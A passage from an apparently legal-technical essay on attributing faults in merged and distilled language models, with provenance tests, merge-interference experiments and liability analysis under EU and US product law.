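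Zhang and colleagues tested their method, Stemma, on 770 pairs drawn from 56 models, including merged and distilled ones. At a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs, while four older methods detected between 7% and 19%. Much of the gap came from differences in how the models received their questions. When every model received plain text, Stemma detected 89.8% and the best older method detected 81.6%.

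A false-match rate of 1% is low for checking one suspected parent but high for a search, because comparing a model with 1,000 unrelated ones would produce about ten false matches. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their score alone to attribute a model to someone.

Their test would not help much in a dispute between Q and R, because it counts any two models from the same family as related, and P's, Q's, R's and M's models are all from one family. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares models' answers to 250 knowledge questions, likewise concludes that outputs cannot reliably establish exact provenance.

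*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for finding several ancestors of a model. The test checks whether the candidate closest to the model is closer than chance would explain. If so, it adds that candidate to the list of ancestors and repeats the check on the rest until none stands out. The researchers collected 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the test found both in 96% of cases, and its lists contained 2.1 models on average. But these ancestors were successive steps in a chain, such as a base model and its fine-tune, so the result may not hold for the two parents of a merged model.

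Developers can make a model easier to identify by planting a fingerprint in it, such as an unusual answer to a secret question. Merging the model with others can erase the fingerprint. *CTCC* (2025) found that fingerprints fade as the marked model's share of the merged model falls, and that one kind failed even when that share was 80%. A newer design in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) survived at a 40% share with all four merging methods tested.

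A developer that planted nothing in its model may still be able to identify the model from its training records. Models tend to memorise recent training examples better than early ones, and *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test for whether a suspect model's behaviour correlates with the order of a developer's training data. P could use this test only if it had recorded that order.

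### Three kinds of fault

Ancestry tests can show that R's changes are in M's model, but not that they caused the wrong wiring advice. The error could have come from one parent model, from M's choice of merging method or proportions, or from combining two models that each work properly on their own.

A simplified calculation shows how these cases differ. Let m be a model's margin on a question, meaning how much higher it scores the right answer than the best wrong one. A positive margin gives the right answer. If the fine-tuners' changes are small, their effects on the margin roughly add up:

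m_M ≈ m_P + λ_Q(m_Q − m_P) + λ_R(m_R − m_P)

| P's margin | Q's margin | R's margin | Average (λ = ½ each) | Both changes at full strength (λ = 1 each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +3 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| +3 | +3 | −5 | −1 | −5 |
| +3 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

In the top row, R's model gives a wrong answer but averaging corrects it. In the middle row, R's error is too large for averaging to correct. In the bottom row, both parent models answer correctly, and M would cause an error only by adding both changes at full strength. According to this formula, if two models both answer correctly, their equal average always does too. If that average gives a wrong answer, the two sets of changes must interact in a way the formula leaves out.

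Experiments with deliberately harmful parent models, including those in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026), show that a merged model largely keeps harmful behaviour that both parents share. Harmful behaviour from only one parent tends to fade, but the obvious warning signs sometimes fade before the narrower fault does. A merged model that passes a general safety test may therefore still give bad advice on one subject.

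A fault can lie in the method or proportions used to merge the models. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. One learned to sort medical requests into four levels of harm and got 77% right. The other learned to refuse harmful requests that users had disguised, and refused 88% of them. They then merged the two in equal shares, using four methods. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of the disguised requests, but at most 13% of their harm ratings were right, which is worse than guessing.

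Neither parent was faulty at its own task. The refusal training had changed the weights four to five times as much as the other training, which probably explains why it dominated the merge. Choudhary and colleagues repeated the experiment with a refusal model trained on about 9,000 examples instead of 262,000. The merged models differed only in merging method, and their refusal rates ranged from 29% to 69%. If a modifier used the worst method and someone was hurt because the model failed to refuse, the choice of method would be a likely cause. The study tested only one small model and merged the parents only in equal shares, so other proportions might have preserved both abilities.

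The proportions of a merge also affect its behavior. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, each with its own base model. Scores on a test of toxic output got worse as the base model's share grew, while scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. But merges can do worse than both parents, as *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) found on hard mathematics problems, so this is not guaranteed. The comparison with the base model also matters little to a customer who would otherwise have used the safer, instruction-tuned model.

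Some faults appear only when models are combined. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) trained pairs of models to handle ambiguous requests in opposite ways. For example, one model sorted a list upwards and the other downwards when the request gave no direction. Each parent scored 23% to 25% on these requests, while the merged models scored 2%, 12% and 16% in three runs. Models trained on unrelated tasks merged without this damage, even after much longer training.

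Wiring advice could fail in the same way. Suppose Q was trained on American manuals, in which a black wire is live, and R on old British ones, in which black is neutral. Each model gives consistent instructions for its own market, but the merged model might switch conventions partway through a set of instructions.

M can look for such conflicts before merging by putting the same questions to both parents. Across 39 pairs of models, Gilestro found that the more often two parents disagreed, the more accuracy the merge lost (a rank correlation of 0.45). The distance between the parents' weights did not predict the loss. The correlation with disagreement is only moderate, so M would still have to test the merged model. Song and Zheng recommend checking safety separately for different abilities, because a merged model can be safe in some areas and not in others.

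Faults can also build up over repeated merges. In another of Gilestro's experiments, three lines of models learned one new skill in each of six generations. Lines that merged with another every generation ended at 27% accuracy, compared with 80% for lines that never merged. Introducing conflicting skills earlier or later did not change when the decline began. Such a failure would be hard to blame on one parent or one merge.

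### What the records contain

Most of these tests require a list of candidate parents, and the obvious source is the model's public record. In the 760,460 records from their licence audit, Stalnaker and colleagues found that only 15.4% of models declared a base model, and only 5,673 models had two or more recorded parents. Some models with no declared parent really have none, but almost every model has training data and only 9.9% named a dataset, which suggests that many records are incomplete. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a separate count in which over 60% of models had no documented parent.

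The information that exists is often ambiguous. Stalnaker and colleagues found 16,477 references that named a base model without its owner. The name "roberta-base", for example, could refer to the well-known model or to any of 39 others. They also found 675 models listed as their own parent. Even popular models can be poorly documented. An OpenAI image model with 5.8 million downloads had an almost empty model card (the page that describes a model).

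A bill of materials for AI is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a product. It could make tracing much easier, but software that compiles one automatically has to rely on these same records and would have trouble reading some of them. Stalnaker and colleagues could not retrieve 7,258 model records through Hugging Face's programming interface, nearly always because visitors first had to accept the owner's terms.

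For a merge, M should record a hash of each parent file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. The parent's name is not enough, because a developer can replace a file without changing its name. M should also record the merging method, each parent's share and the software version. Some methods drop part of each parent's changes at random, and for these M also needs to keep the random seed. Anyone with the parent files can then repeat the merge and check that the result matches the model M sold. These records take almost no effort to keep, and without them M may be unable to show that a fault came from someone else.

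### The worked example

D's log should show the customer's question, the instructions and documents that D's software added, the model version and the answer. An examiner can use the log to ask M's model the question again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the examiner should ask perhaps 1,000 times and count the dangerous answers.

The examiner can then build two more models, each leaving out one fine-tuner's changes. The model without R's changes is the equal average of P's and Q's models. M could also sell this averaged model to comply with R's licence. The model without Q's changes is the equal average of P's and R's models.

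If f is the share of dangerous answers, the part of M's error rate that arises only when both sets of changes are present is:

I = f(M) − f(without R) − f(without Q) + f(P)

These invented results show how to interpret the comparison. With 1,000 answers per model, a rate of 30% is accurate to within about 3 percentage points.

| P's model | Without R's changes | Without Q's changes | M's model | I | Likely source |
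|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 29% | 30% | 0 | R's changes |
| 1% | 28% | 3% | 30% | 0 | Q's changes |
| 30% | 30% | 29% | 30% | +1 | P's base model |
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 30% | +26 | The combination |
| 1% | 30% | 29% | 31% | −27 | Q's or R's changes, either of which is enough |

P's base model may answer badly for reasons unrelated to wiring, because developers usually teach a model to follow instructions by fine-tuning it. The examiner should therefore also compare the probability that each model assigns to the dangerous instruction.

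Other tests can show whether M or D contributed:

| Test | Outcome | What it would prove |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the merge from M's records | The result differs from the model M sold | M's records are wrong, or M changed something else |
| Ask M's model without D's instructions and documents | The error disappears | D's software contributed |
| Ask Q's and R's published models | Only R's makes the error | R's model had the fault before M merged it |
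| Ask Q's and R's published models | Neither makes the error | The merge brought the error out |
| Change the shares or the merging method | The error disappears | M could have avoided it by merging differently |
| Change the shares or the merging method | The error remains | Those choices probably did not cause it |

Testing R's published model shows whether that model makes the mistake, while removing R's changes from the merge shows whether the merge would make it without them. R's model may make the same mistake as M's even though the merge would have made it anyway. R's changes may also be necessary for the error even when R's own model answers correctly, as in the example of the black wire. It would then be misleading to call R's model defective just because removing its changes solves the problem.

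If Q's changes alone or R's changes alone would have caused the error, removing one set does not remove the error. A simple test of whether the accident would have happened without Q or R, applied to each in turn, therefore clears both. The examiner knows that each contributed a sufficient cause, so this differs from cases in which nobody can identify the wrongdoer, some of which have special rules in US law.

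These tests require all four sets of weights. P, Q and R have published theirs, but the injured customer would have to get M's weights from M or D, if necessary through the disclosure rules of EU product liability law. Even then, the tests would show only whose changes produced the error. To find out why R's changes produced it, the examiner would need R's training data.

Other ways of combining models need different tests. If M had joined separate blocks, the examiner could test them by swapping one block at a time. *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (2025) used this kind of swap to find out which part of a model matters for reasoning. Replacing one type of module in an ordinary model with the same module from a reasoning model let the ordinary model solve competition problems it had previously failed. If D's product called several unchanged models, the examiner might be able to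 identify the faulty one from D's log alone.

Distillation is the hardest case, because an examiner cannot remove one teacher's contribution from the student's weights and would have to train the student again without that teacher's outputs. For the 100-billion-parameter student described earlier, that could take over 10^24 FLOP, and buying that much computing would cost far more than an injured customer could afford.

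## Liability to injured people under EU product law

D's customer can claim compensation under EU product liability law by showing that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, without showing that anyone was careless. The European Parliament and Council rewrote these rules to cover software in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). M can be liable for the whole loss under the directive, even though it is probably not the provider of its model under the AI Act. The one-third threshold in the European Commission's guidelines doesn't protect M from this liability, because the guidelines apply only to the AI Act and expressly exclude liability law.

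### When and where the rules apply

Member states must bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products placed on the EU market after that date, and the 1985 directive continues to apply to earlier ones.

Germany's Bundestag passed the law implementing the directive on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that it applies from 9 December. Austria is late, and on 4 December its parliament had only a ministry's draft and no government bill. A directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties, so in a country that misses the deadline, an injured person has to rely on the old national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

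The main rules should differ little between countries once they have adopted their laws, because the directive forbids both stricter and looser ones. The Bundesrat (2026), which represents the German states, pointed to the cost for manufacturers, especially component makers. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, an expert opinion for the Bundestag, Wagner (2026) considers complaints about excessive burdens pointless at this stage, because Germany may implement the directive but not correct it.

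A single claim can fall under both the old and the new rules. If P, Q and R published their models before 9 December 2026, and M and D started selling theirs afterwards, the new rules cover M and D, but the old ones probably cover the other three. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the old rules. It is also unclear whether the relevant date for software is the first sale of a version or the delivery of each copy.

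### Whether wrong advice is a defective product

The directive covers software however a company supplies it, including as a remote service, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It doesn't mention model weights separately, but its definition of a component includes any intangible item, so M's model is at least a component of D's assistant. This holds even though a file of weights does nothing until a program runs it, because the same is true of many software components.

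A more serious obstacle for the customer is that the directive does not treat information as a product. This follows the Court of Justice's 2021 ruling in *Krone*. A newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. Wagner concludes that the same applies to a chatbot's grossly wrong medical advice, even if it harms someone's health. On that view, wrong wiring advice also falls outside the directive, and the customer has no claim under it against anyone.

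There are good arguments against this. The directive's examples of excluded information are media files, e-books and mere source code, whose content is fixed in advance. D's assistant produces its answer by running, and the directive covers software because it can cause damage "through its execution". The directive also counts the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a component, although traffic data is information. Wagner accepts that the distinction between products and services, one of the grounds for *Krone*, has become shaky now that the directive covers some services.

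Wagner argues for excluding information from product liability mainly because the concept of a defect can't balance freedom of information against the protection of personality. That is convincing for a chatbot that defames someone, but much less so for wiring instructions, where there is little to balance. The claim should therefore succeed, but only the Court of Justice can settle this. The exclusion would hardly matter if the assistant had acted instead of advising, for instance by switching the power back on through a smart fuse box while the customer was holding the wires.

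If Wagner is right that information is not a product, the customer has to rely on a contract with D or on national negligence law. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for such negligence claims, which would have given injured people access to evidence and a linked presumption of causation. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, which Wagner welcomes. The customer would therefore lose the Product Liability Directive's help with evidence as well as its liability without fault.

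### What makes a model defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. An assistant that gives useless but harmless advice is therefore not defective in this sense.

A court must consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presents the product and how people can be expected to use it. D offers its assistant for help with repairs, so customers may expect its instructions about electricity to be safe. A notice that AI can make mistakes would not be enough, because warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

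The directive does not set an acceptable error rate. If M's model gives dangerous answers to 30% of wiring questions, as in the test results above, a court would almost certainly find D's assistant defective. A rate of 1% would be harder to judge, and D might argue that printed manuals and human electricians also make mistakes. Installing a safer model later does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

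The standard is lower for the upstream models. P offers a base model for many purposes and may warn developers that it isn't ready for consumers. The same wrong answer could then make D's assistant defective but not P's model. P might then not be liable, because the maker of a component is liable only if the component itself was defective.

### Who counts as a manufacturer

A manufacturer is anyone who develops or produces a product, has it designed or produced, or presents itself as the maker by putting its name on the product. D is the manufacturer of the assistant and is liable even if the fault came entirely from M's model, because a manufacturer is responsible for defective components it built in. M is liable alongside D if its model was defective and made the assistant defective.

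It is less obvious that P, Q and R made components of M's model, because averaging leaves no separable parts. But the directive's definition of a component includes raw materials, which also lose their separate form in production, as flour does in a cake. By analogy, each of their models is a component of the merge. A teacher used for distillation is probably not a component of the student, because M trains the student only on the teacher's outputs. If the student reproduces a teacher's dangerous mistake, M and D probably have to compensate the customer without a contribution from the teacher's developer.

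If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer and from the manufacturer's authorised representative. The directive defines this representative as someone in the EU with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for the manufacturer. That probably includes the representative that a non-European model provider must appoint under the AI Act. If P is American and its model is defective, the representative that keeps P's documents in the EU could therefore have to pay for the customer's injury.

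### Modifying a model outside its maker's control

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it is liable as a manufacturer. Product safety law determines which modifications are substantial. If that law sets no threshold, the directive treats a modification as substantial when it both makes an unforeseen change to the product's performance, purpose or type and creates a new, different or greater hazard. The Blue Guide uses nearly the same two conditions.

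Neither condition refers to training compute. Suppose Q's model gives dangerous answers to 2% of wiring questions and M's merged model does so for 30%. If Q didn't foresee such a change, the modification is substantial, even though the merge took M only minutes. For a high-risk AI system, a court would probably start from the AI Act's definition, which depends on compliance and intended purpose.

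M is a manufacturer even if its merge is not a substantial modification, because it developed the merged model and sells it under its own name, and either is enough. The rule on modification matters more for a company that changes a model and passes it on under the original name, such as a hosting service that compresses P's model to save memory. If the compression makes the model more dangerous, the hosting service becomes liable as a manufacturer.

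The words "outside the manufacturer's control" create a problem for openly licensed models. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and P's licence allows anyone to modify its model. On a literal reading, every permitted merge would be within P's control, and P could be liable for defects that others introduced years later. The problem is more visible in the bill behind the German law, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), which refers simply to modifications without the manufacturer's consent.

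This reading goes too far. Under the directive, a manufacturer doesn't consent to someone adding a component merely by making this technically possible or not prohibiting it. A public licence goes further, but it gives copyright permission to strangers in advance. Courts should require consent to a particular modification, which P could give only if it knew about the merge. Otherwise the developers with the most generous licences would face the greatest liability.

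### The component maker's defence

Under the directive, the maker of a defective component is not liable if it proves that the product's defect is attributable to the product's design or to instructions from the product's manufacturer.

M could use this defence if D's software caused the error. Suppose D instructed M's model always to give complete repair steps and never to suggest an electrician. If the model normally refuses risky wiring questions but answers them under D's instruction, the defect is attributable to D's design.

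Q and R have a similar argument against M. In the earlier example of the black wire, each fine-tune gives correct instructions for its own market, but the merged model mixes up the two conventions. M decided to combine them, so the defect lies in the design of M's model. Q and R may not need the defence, since neither of their models was defective.

The defence is weaker if R's own model gave the dangerous answer. R could argue that M should never have put a research model into a consumer product, or should have given it a smaller share in the average. M's choices did contribute to the defect, but the directive doesn't state whether a partial contribution by the product's designer is enough for the defence. It probably isn't, because nearly every manufacturer could have chosen a better component, and component makers would then almost always escape liability.

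### The modifier's defence

A company that would be liable only because it substantially modified a product can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part its modification did not affect. The rule makes sense for repaired goods, because a company that fits new batteries in used phones shouldn't have to pay if the original charger catches fire.

M can hardly use this defence for its average. A weight keeps its value only where Q's and R's values were already equal:

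½θ_Q + ½θ_R = θ_Q only if θ_Q = θ_R

Full fine-tuning changes nearly all weights, so few would be equal. If Q and R had both left some layers of P's model frozen, averaging would leave those layers as P made them. M could argue that they are an unaffected part, but would have to prove that the defect relates only to them, even though the model's answer depends on all its layers together.

M may also be unable to use the defence at all, because the defence is for someone who modifies a product, and M arguably made a new product out of two others. If so, M would be an ordinary manufacturer, responsible for everything it put in, including parts it never changed.

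Joined models are more promising, but a distinct part is not always an unaffected part of the original product. Suppose M starts with a language model, attaches another developer's image encoder and trains only a small connecting layer. A customer uploads a photograph, and the combined model gives a dangerous answer.

| Where the defect lies | Can M use the modifier's defence? |
|---|---|
| The language model, whose weights M left unchanged | Probably, if the language model makes the same mistake by itself |
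| The image encoder, which M added | Probably not, because adding the encoder was the modification |
| The connecting layer | No |
| The language model, after M trained all parts together | Probably not |

If M had instead bought a finished image-and-language model and retrained only its connecting layer, both larger blocks would be unaffected parts. The outcome therefore depends on both what M started with and which weights it changed.

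An adapter's developer can make a similar argument, since the adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged. The developer can switch the adapter off and ask the base model the same question. If the answer is just as dangerous, the defect probably relates to the unaffected base model.

### Other defences

Two other defences will seldom help M or D. A manufacturer is normally not liable if the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. This defence does not cover defects caused by software or updates within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. D is therefore still liable if its assistant was safe at launch and became dangerous when D installed M's merge.

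A manufacturer is also not liable if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Wagner knows of no German manufacturer that succeeded with this defence in forty years. M would find the defence particularly hard to prove, because a few hundred test questions would reveal that a third of the wiring answers were dangerous. It does not matter whether M ran such a test.

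### Free software and the companies that use it

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Publishing the software on a site such as Hugging Face does not end this exemption unless the developer does so as part of a business. Charging for the software makes the activity commercial. So does requiring personal data, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

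Supplying a model for free is therefore not enough to qualify for the exclusion. The directive covers products that companies give away for business reasons, such as weights published to attract customers for hosting or consulting. Januschewsky is not certain but would not expect the exclusion to cover a free tool that a business offers on its website. A company that publishes weights for business reasons can often keep the AI Act's open-source exemption, so it could be exempt from documenting its model and still be liable if the model injures someone.

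A developer with a restrictive licence may escape liability too. R's non-commercial licence is not an open-source licence, so the exclusion does not cover R's model. But R is liable only if it placed the model on the market, which requires supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A university group that published its model purely for research is probably not liable. If R is instead a start-up that offers a free research version and sells commercial licences, the directive probably covers it.

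A company that builds non-commercial free software into its own product is liable for defects in that software. The German bill follows the same rule and exempts only the software's developer. If the directive does not cover R and R's changes caused the dangerous advice, the customer can still claim compensation from M and D.

The modifier's defence could leave an injured person with nobody to claim from. Suppose a university gives away a language model, and M attaches an encoder and sells the result directly to consumers. The university is outside the directive, and if the defect is in the unchanged language model, M could argue that its modification didn't affect that part. Courts should avoid this outcome by treating M as a manufacturer that used the language model as a component, which is how the directive deals with free software in commercial products.

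### What an injured person can recover

Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Damage | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property used at least partly for private purposes | Yes |
| Damage to property used only for work | No |
| Loss of data not used for professional purposes | Yes |
| Damage to the defective product itself | No |
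| Financial loss alone, loss of privacy or discrimination | No, though other laws may apply |

In the worked example, the customer can claim medical costs and lost earnings, and compensation for pain where national law provides it. The customer can also claim for the ruined appliance, because the defective product is the assistant, not the appliance. If the customer were an electrician who used the appliance only for work, the directive would cover the injury but not the appliance. An applicant who lost a job because D's ranking tool discriminated has no claim under the directive.

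If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim full compensation from any one of them. Suppose the customer's loss is €40,000, and the court reduces the compensation by a quarter because the customer ignored an instruction to switch off the power. The customer can demand the remaining €30,000 from D alone, even if R bears nearly all the blame. How the companies then share the cost is a matter between them. Licence or contract terms that disclaim liability have no effect against an injured person.

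The customer has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Claims also expire ten years after the product came onto the market, or after up to 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. If P released its model in 2027 and M released its merge in 2031, a customer injured in 2038 could sue M but not P.

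### Disclosure and presumptions

The customer must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. The companies hold much of the evidence, so a court can order a defendant to disclose what it has once the customer has shown that the claim is plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may see a document. A defendant may also have to compile new documents from its records. D can ask the customer for evidence in return, such as photographs of the wiring.

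The directive gives the customer a right to evidence only from the defendant. If D hosts the merged model, D can hand over the weights. If M runs the model remotely, D has only its own logs, and a customer who sued D alone may not be able to get the weights. That gives the customer good reason to sue M as well.

The court must also presume some facts in the customer's favour, though a defendant can rebut them.

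| What happened or what the customer shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant did not disclose relevant evidence as ordered | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | A defect |
| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The causal link |
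| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The effect of breaching a safety rule is unclear. Wagner points out that the directive in one place treats a product as defective if it lacks legally required safety, but in another only presumes a defect if the product breaks a safety rule. A breach of the AI Act would probably not help D's customer, because the assistant isn't high-risk and the Act's documentation duties for models are not meant to prevent electric shocks.

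The presumption for difficult cases is more useful. The directive lists machine learning as an example of technical complexity, and the customer does not have to explain how the model works or prove that explaining it would be hard. M could reply that comparing four sets of weights takes little effort once the court has them. A similar test for a distilled model would mean repeating the training, so the claim of difficulty is much easier to accept there.

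Even so, this presumption helps the customer more against M and D than against the upstream developers. Suppose the evidence shows that the merged model is dangerous, but the danger could equally plausibly have come from P's weights, Q's changes or R's changes. The customer can succeed against D or M without identifying the source, because each is responsible for its whole product. Against R, the customer can show only a one-in-three chance that R's model was the source, which a court would hardly consider likely.

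### The worked example

Who is liable depends on the source of the error, assuming that all five companies placed their products on the market after 9 December 2026, that P, Q and R acted commercially, and that the exclusion of information doesn't apply.

| Source of the dangerous advice | Liable to the customer | Probably not liable |
|---|---|---|
| R's changes | D, M and R | P and Q |
| Q's changes | D, M and Q | P and R |
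| P's base model | D, M, P, and Q and R for building on it | Nobody |
| Q's or R's changes, either of which is enough | D, M, Q and R | P |
| The combination of two sound models | D and M | P, Q and R |
| D's instructions or documents | D | M, P, Q and R |

Where the table lists P, Q or R as liable, each is liable only if its own model was also defective for the uses it could foresee. P has the best chance of avoiding liability on this ground, because few people would expect an unfinished base model to give safe wiring advice. Q and R have a weaker argument if they trained their models to answer repair questions.

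R can also point out that M broke R's licence by selling the merge. This does not settle the matter, because the test under the directive is whether M built R's model into its product, with or without R's permission. The non-commercial term helps R argue that nobody should have expected its model to be safe for consumers. But if companies often ignored such terms, a court might find that R could foresee this use.

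M is liable in every case except the last, because it chose the models, combined them and sold the result under its name. It remains liable to the customer even if it proves that R caused the error, since each is liable for the whole loss.

D has the weakest position, because it is liable for its assistant wherever the error came from. The customer should normally sue D and M together, because D is the surest source of compensation and M holds the records of the merge.

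## Liability to injured people under US law

In the United States, D's customer would sue mainly under state law, which varies. Most states allow strict liability claims, which require a defect but not carelessness, as under the EU directive. Every state allows negligence claims. As in the EU, D and M are the easiest companies to hold liable. P, Q and R have more defences than they would under the EU directive, though no US court appears to have applied those defences to a merged model.

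### Whether a model is a product

Many courts follow the Restatements, summaries of US law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially. Other things, such as electricity, also count as products if they are distributed and used in a way similar enough to tangible property.

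Courts have usually refused to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and ate poisonous ones. The Ninth Circuit rejected strict liability because the fault lay in the book's ideas, not in its paper and binding. But the same court had accepted strict liability in *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) for a flight chart with two drawings of an airport approach that seemed to have the same scale but didn't. In *Winter*, the court explained that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product.

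D's assistant resembles both. Like the encyclopedia, it gives the customer text to read, but it is also a technical tool that works out each answer from the customer's question.

The leading AI decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app. In its *Order* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida treated the app as a product for claims arising from its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims arising from ideas expressed in the conversations. The court also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

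Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, presents *Garcia* as part of a trend that began with social media. The trend is uneven. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features, but the court would not extend product liability to their platforms, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the companies failed to overturn the verdict.

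AI companies still dispute that chatbots and their outputs are products. OpenAI faces three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and its lawyers argue that ChatGPT can't be a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In a California case, Google makes a similar argument about chatbots' changing outputs, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). As of August 2026, no US appeals court had decided whether a generated answer is a product, according to scenarica's *the warning label*.

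The customer should therefore argue that the fault lies in the design. If M's model mixes up two wiring conventions because of the way M merged it, *Garcia* supports the claim. If R trained its model on a manual with a wrong instruction and M's model repeats it, D can compare the answer to the mushroom encyclopedia. The customer could reply that a repair assistant that displays dangerous instructions without checking them also has a design fault.

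### The component rule

Section 5 of the Restatement (Third) sets out when a commercial supplier of a component is liable for harm caused by the finished product. There are two ways:

- The component was itself defective, and that defect caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

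*Suvada v. White Motor Co.* (1965) illustrates liability for a defective component. A truck's brakes failed, and the truck hit a bus. The Illinois Supreme Court allowed strict liability claims against both the company that sold the truck and the company that made the brake system.

In *Buonanno v. Colmar Belting* (1999), a worker caught an arm in a conveyor. Rhode Island's highest court let a claim proceed against Colmar, which had supplied parts, because of evidence that it had substantially participated in designing the conveyor system. A supplier can be liable on this basis even if its parts aren't defective.

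Working with the customer doesn't always count as substantial participation. In *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), a federal court in Florida held that designing car seats together with the carmaker Saturn was not enough on its own, since most components are designed to work inside a finished product. Under the Restatement's commentary, a supplier that only builds to its customer's specifications or gives technical advice about its own part doesn't substantially participate either.

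The main reason for the rule is that the company assembling the product knows how the parts will work together and can test them. If suppliers of sound parts were liable too, each would have to check every customer's designs, which would be expensive and require expertise in other companies' products. This argument is especially strong for open-weight models, because their developers usually don't know who has downloaded them.

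Courts are even more reluctant to hold suppliers of general materials liable. DuPont sold Teflon to a company that made jaw implants from it, and the implants broke down in patients. DuPont had warned the company that it didn't make Teflon for medical use. In 1996 the Eighth Circuit held that DuPont was not liable to the patients. P could make the same argument about a base model that it offers for many uses and describes as unready for consumers.

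The argument has limits, because P engineered its model and chose what to train it on. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), Florida's Supreme Court ruled for a man who became ill after working with building compounds that other companies had made with Union Carbide's processed asbestos. P therefore can't avoid liability in Florida just by calling its model a raw material.

### Google's role in Garcia

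Garcia sued Google as well as Character Technologies, the start-up that ran the app. The start-up's founders had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it to the public, and left in 2021 to start the company. Google later supplied the start-up with cloud computing. In August 2024, it licensed the start-up's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired the founders.

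Google asked the judge to dismiss the case before hearing any evidence, so the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. In May 2025 the judge allowed the claim against Google as a component maker to continue. Garcia had alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the design of Character.AI, and that the model behind the app "was invented and initially built at Google". The judge found that the alleged defect, a model designed to seem human, could have caused the death.

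The judge also accepted that Google might have substantially participated in the integration, because the start-up allegedly couldn't have built or run its model without Google's cloud and specialised chips. This reasoning is weak because a supplier can be essential to a product without helping to design it. Cars need tyres, for example, but tyre makers usually don't help design the car. The allegation about Google's technology is a better basis for the claim.

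The order contains an important limit for published models. Google would not have supplied a component if the start-up had only used technology similar to LaMDA's that Google had made public. The judge relied on *Levine v. Wyeth* (2010), in which makers of generic drugs had copied the labels of brand-name drugs. The brand-name companies had not supplied a component just because the generic makers chose to use the same text.

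P, Q and R can't rely on this limit for M's merge, because M used their weights to calculate its own rather than copying an idea they had published. The comparison fits distillation better, because a student contains none of its teacher's weights. The teacher's developer is therefore probably not a component supplier under *Garcia*.

California might be less favourable to that developer. In *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), its Supreme Court held that a brand-name drug maker can be liable in negligence when a generic maker repeats the brand-name maker's inadequate warning. However, federal law required the generic maker to copy the label, and a developer has no such duty to copy a teacher model's answers.

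The judge also let Garcia pursue Google for aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help. Google's researchers had allegedly identified the dangers of LaMDA, and Google had tailored its services to the start-up's needs. The judge contrasted this with *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the platforms had offered the same services to everyone. Publishing weights for anyone to download is much closer to *Taamneh*, so this claim would rarely succeed against P, Q or R.

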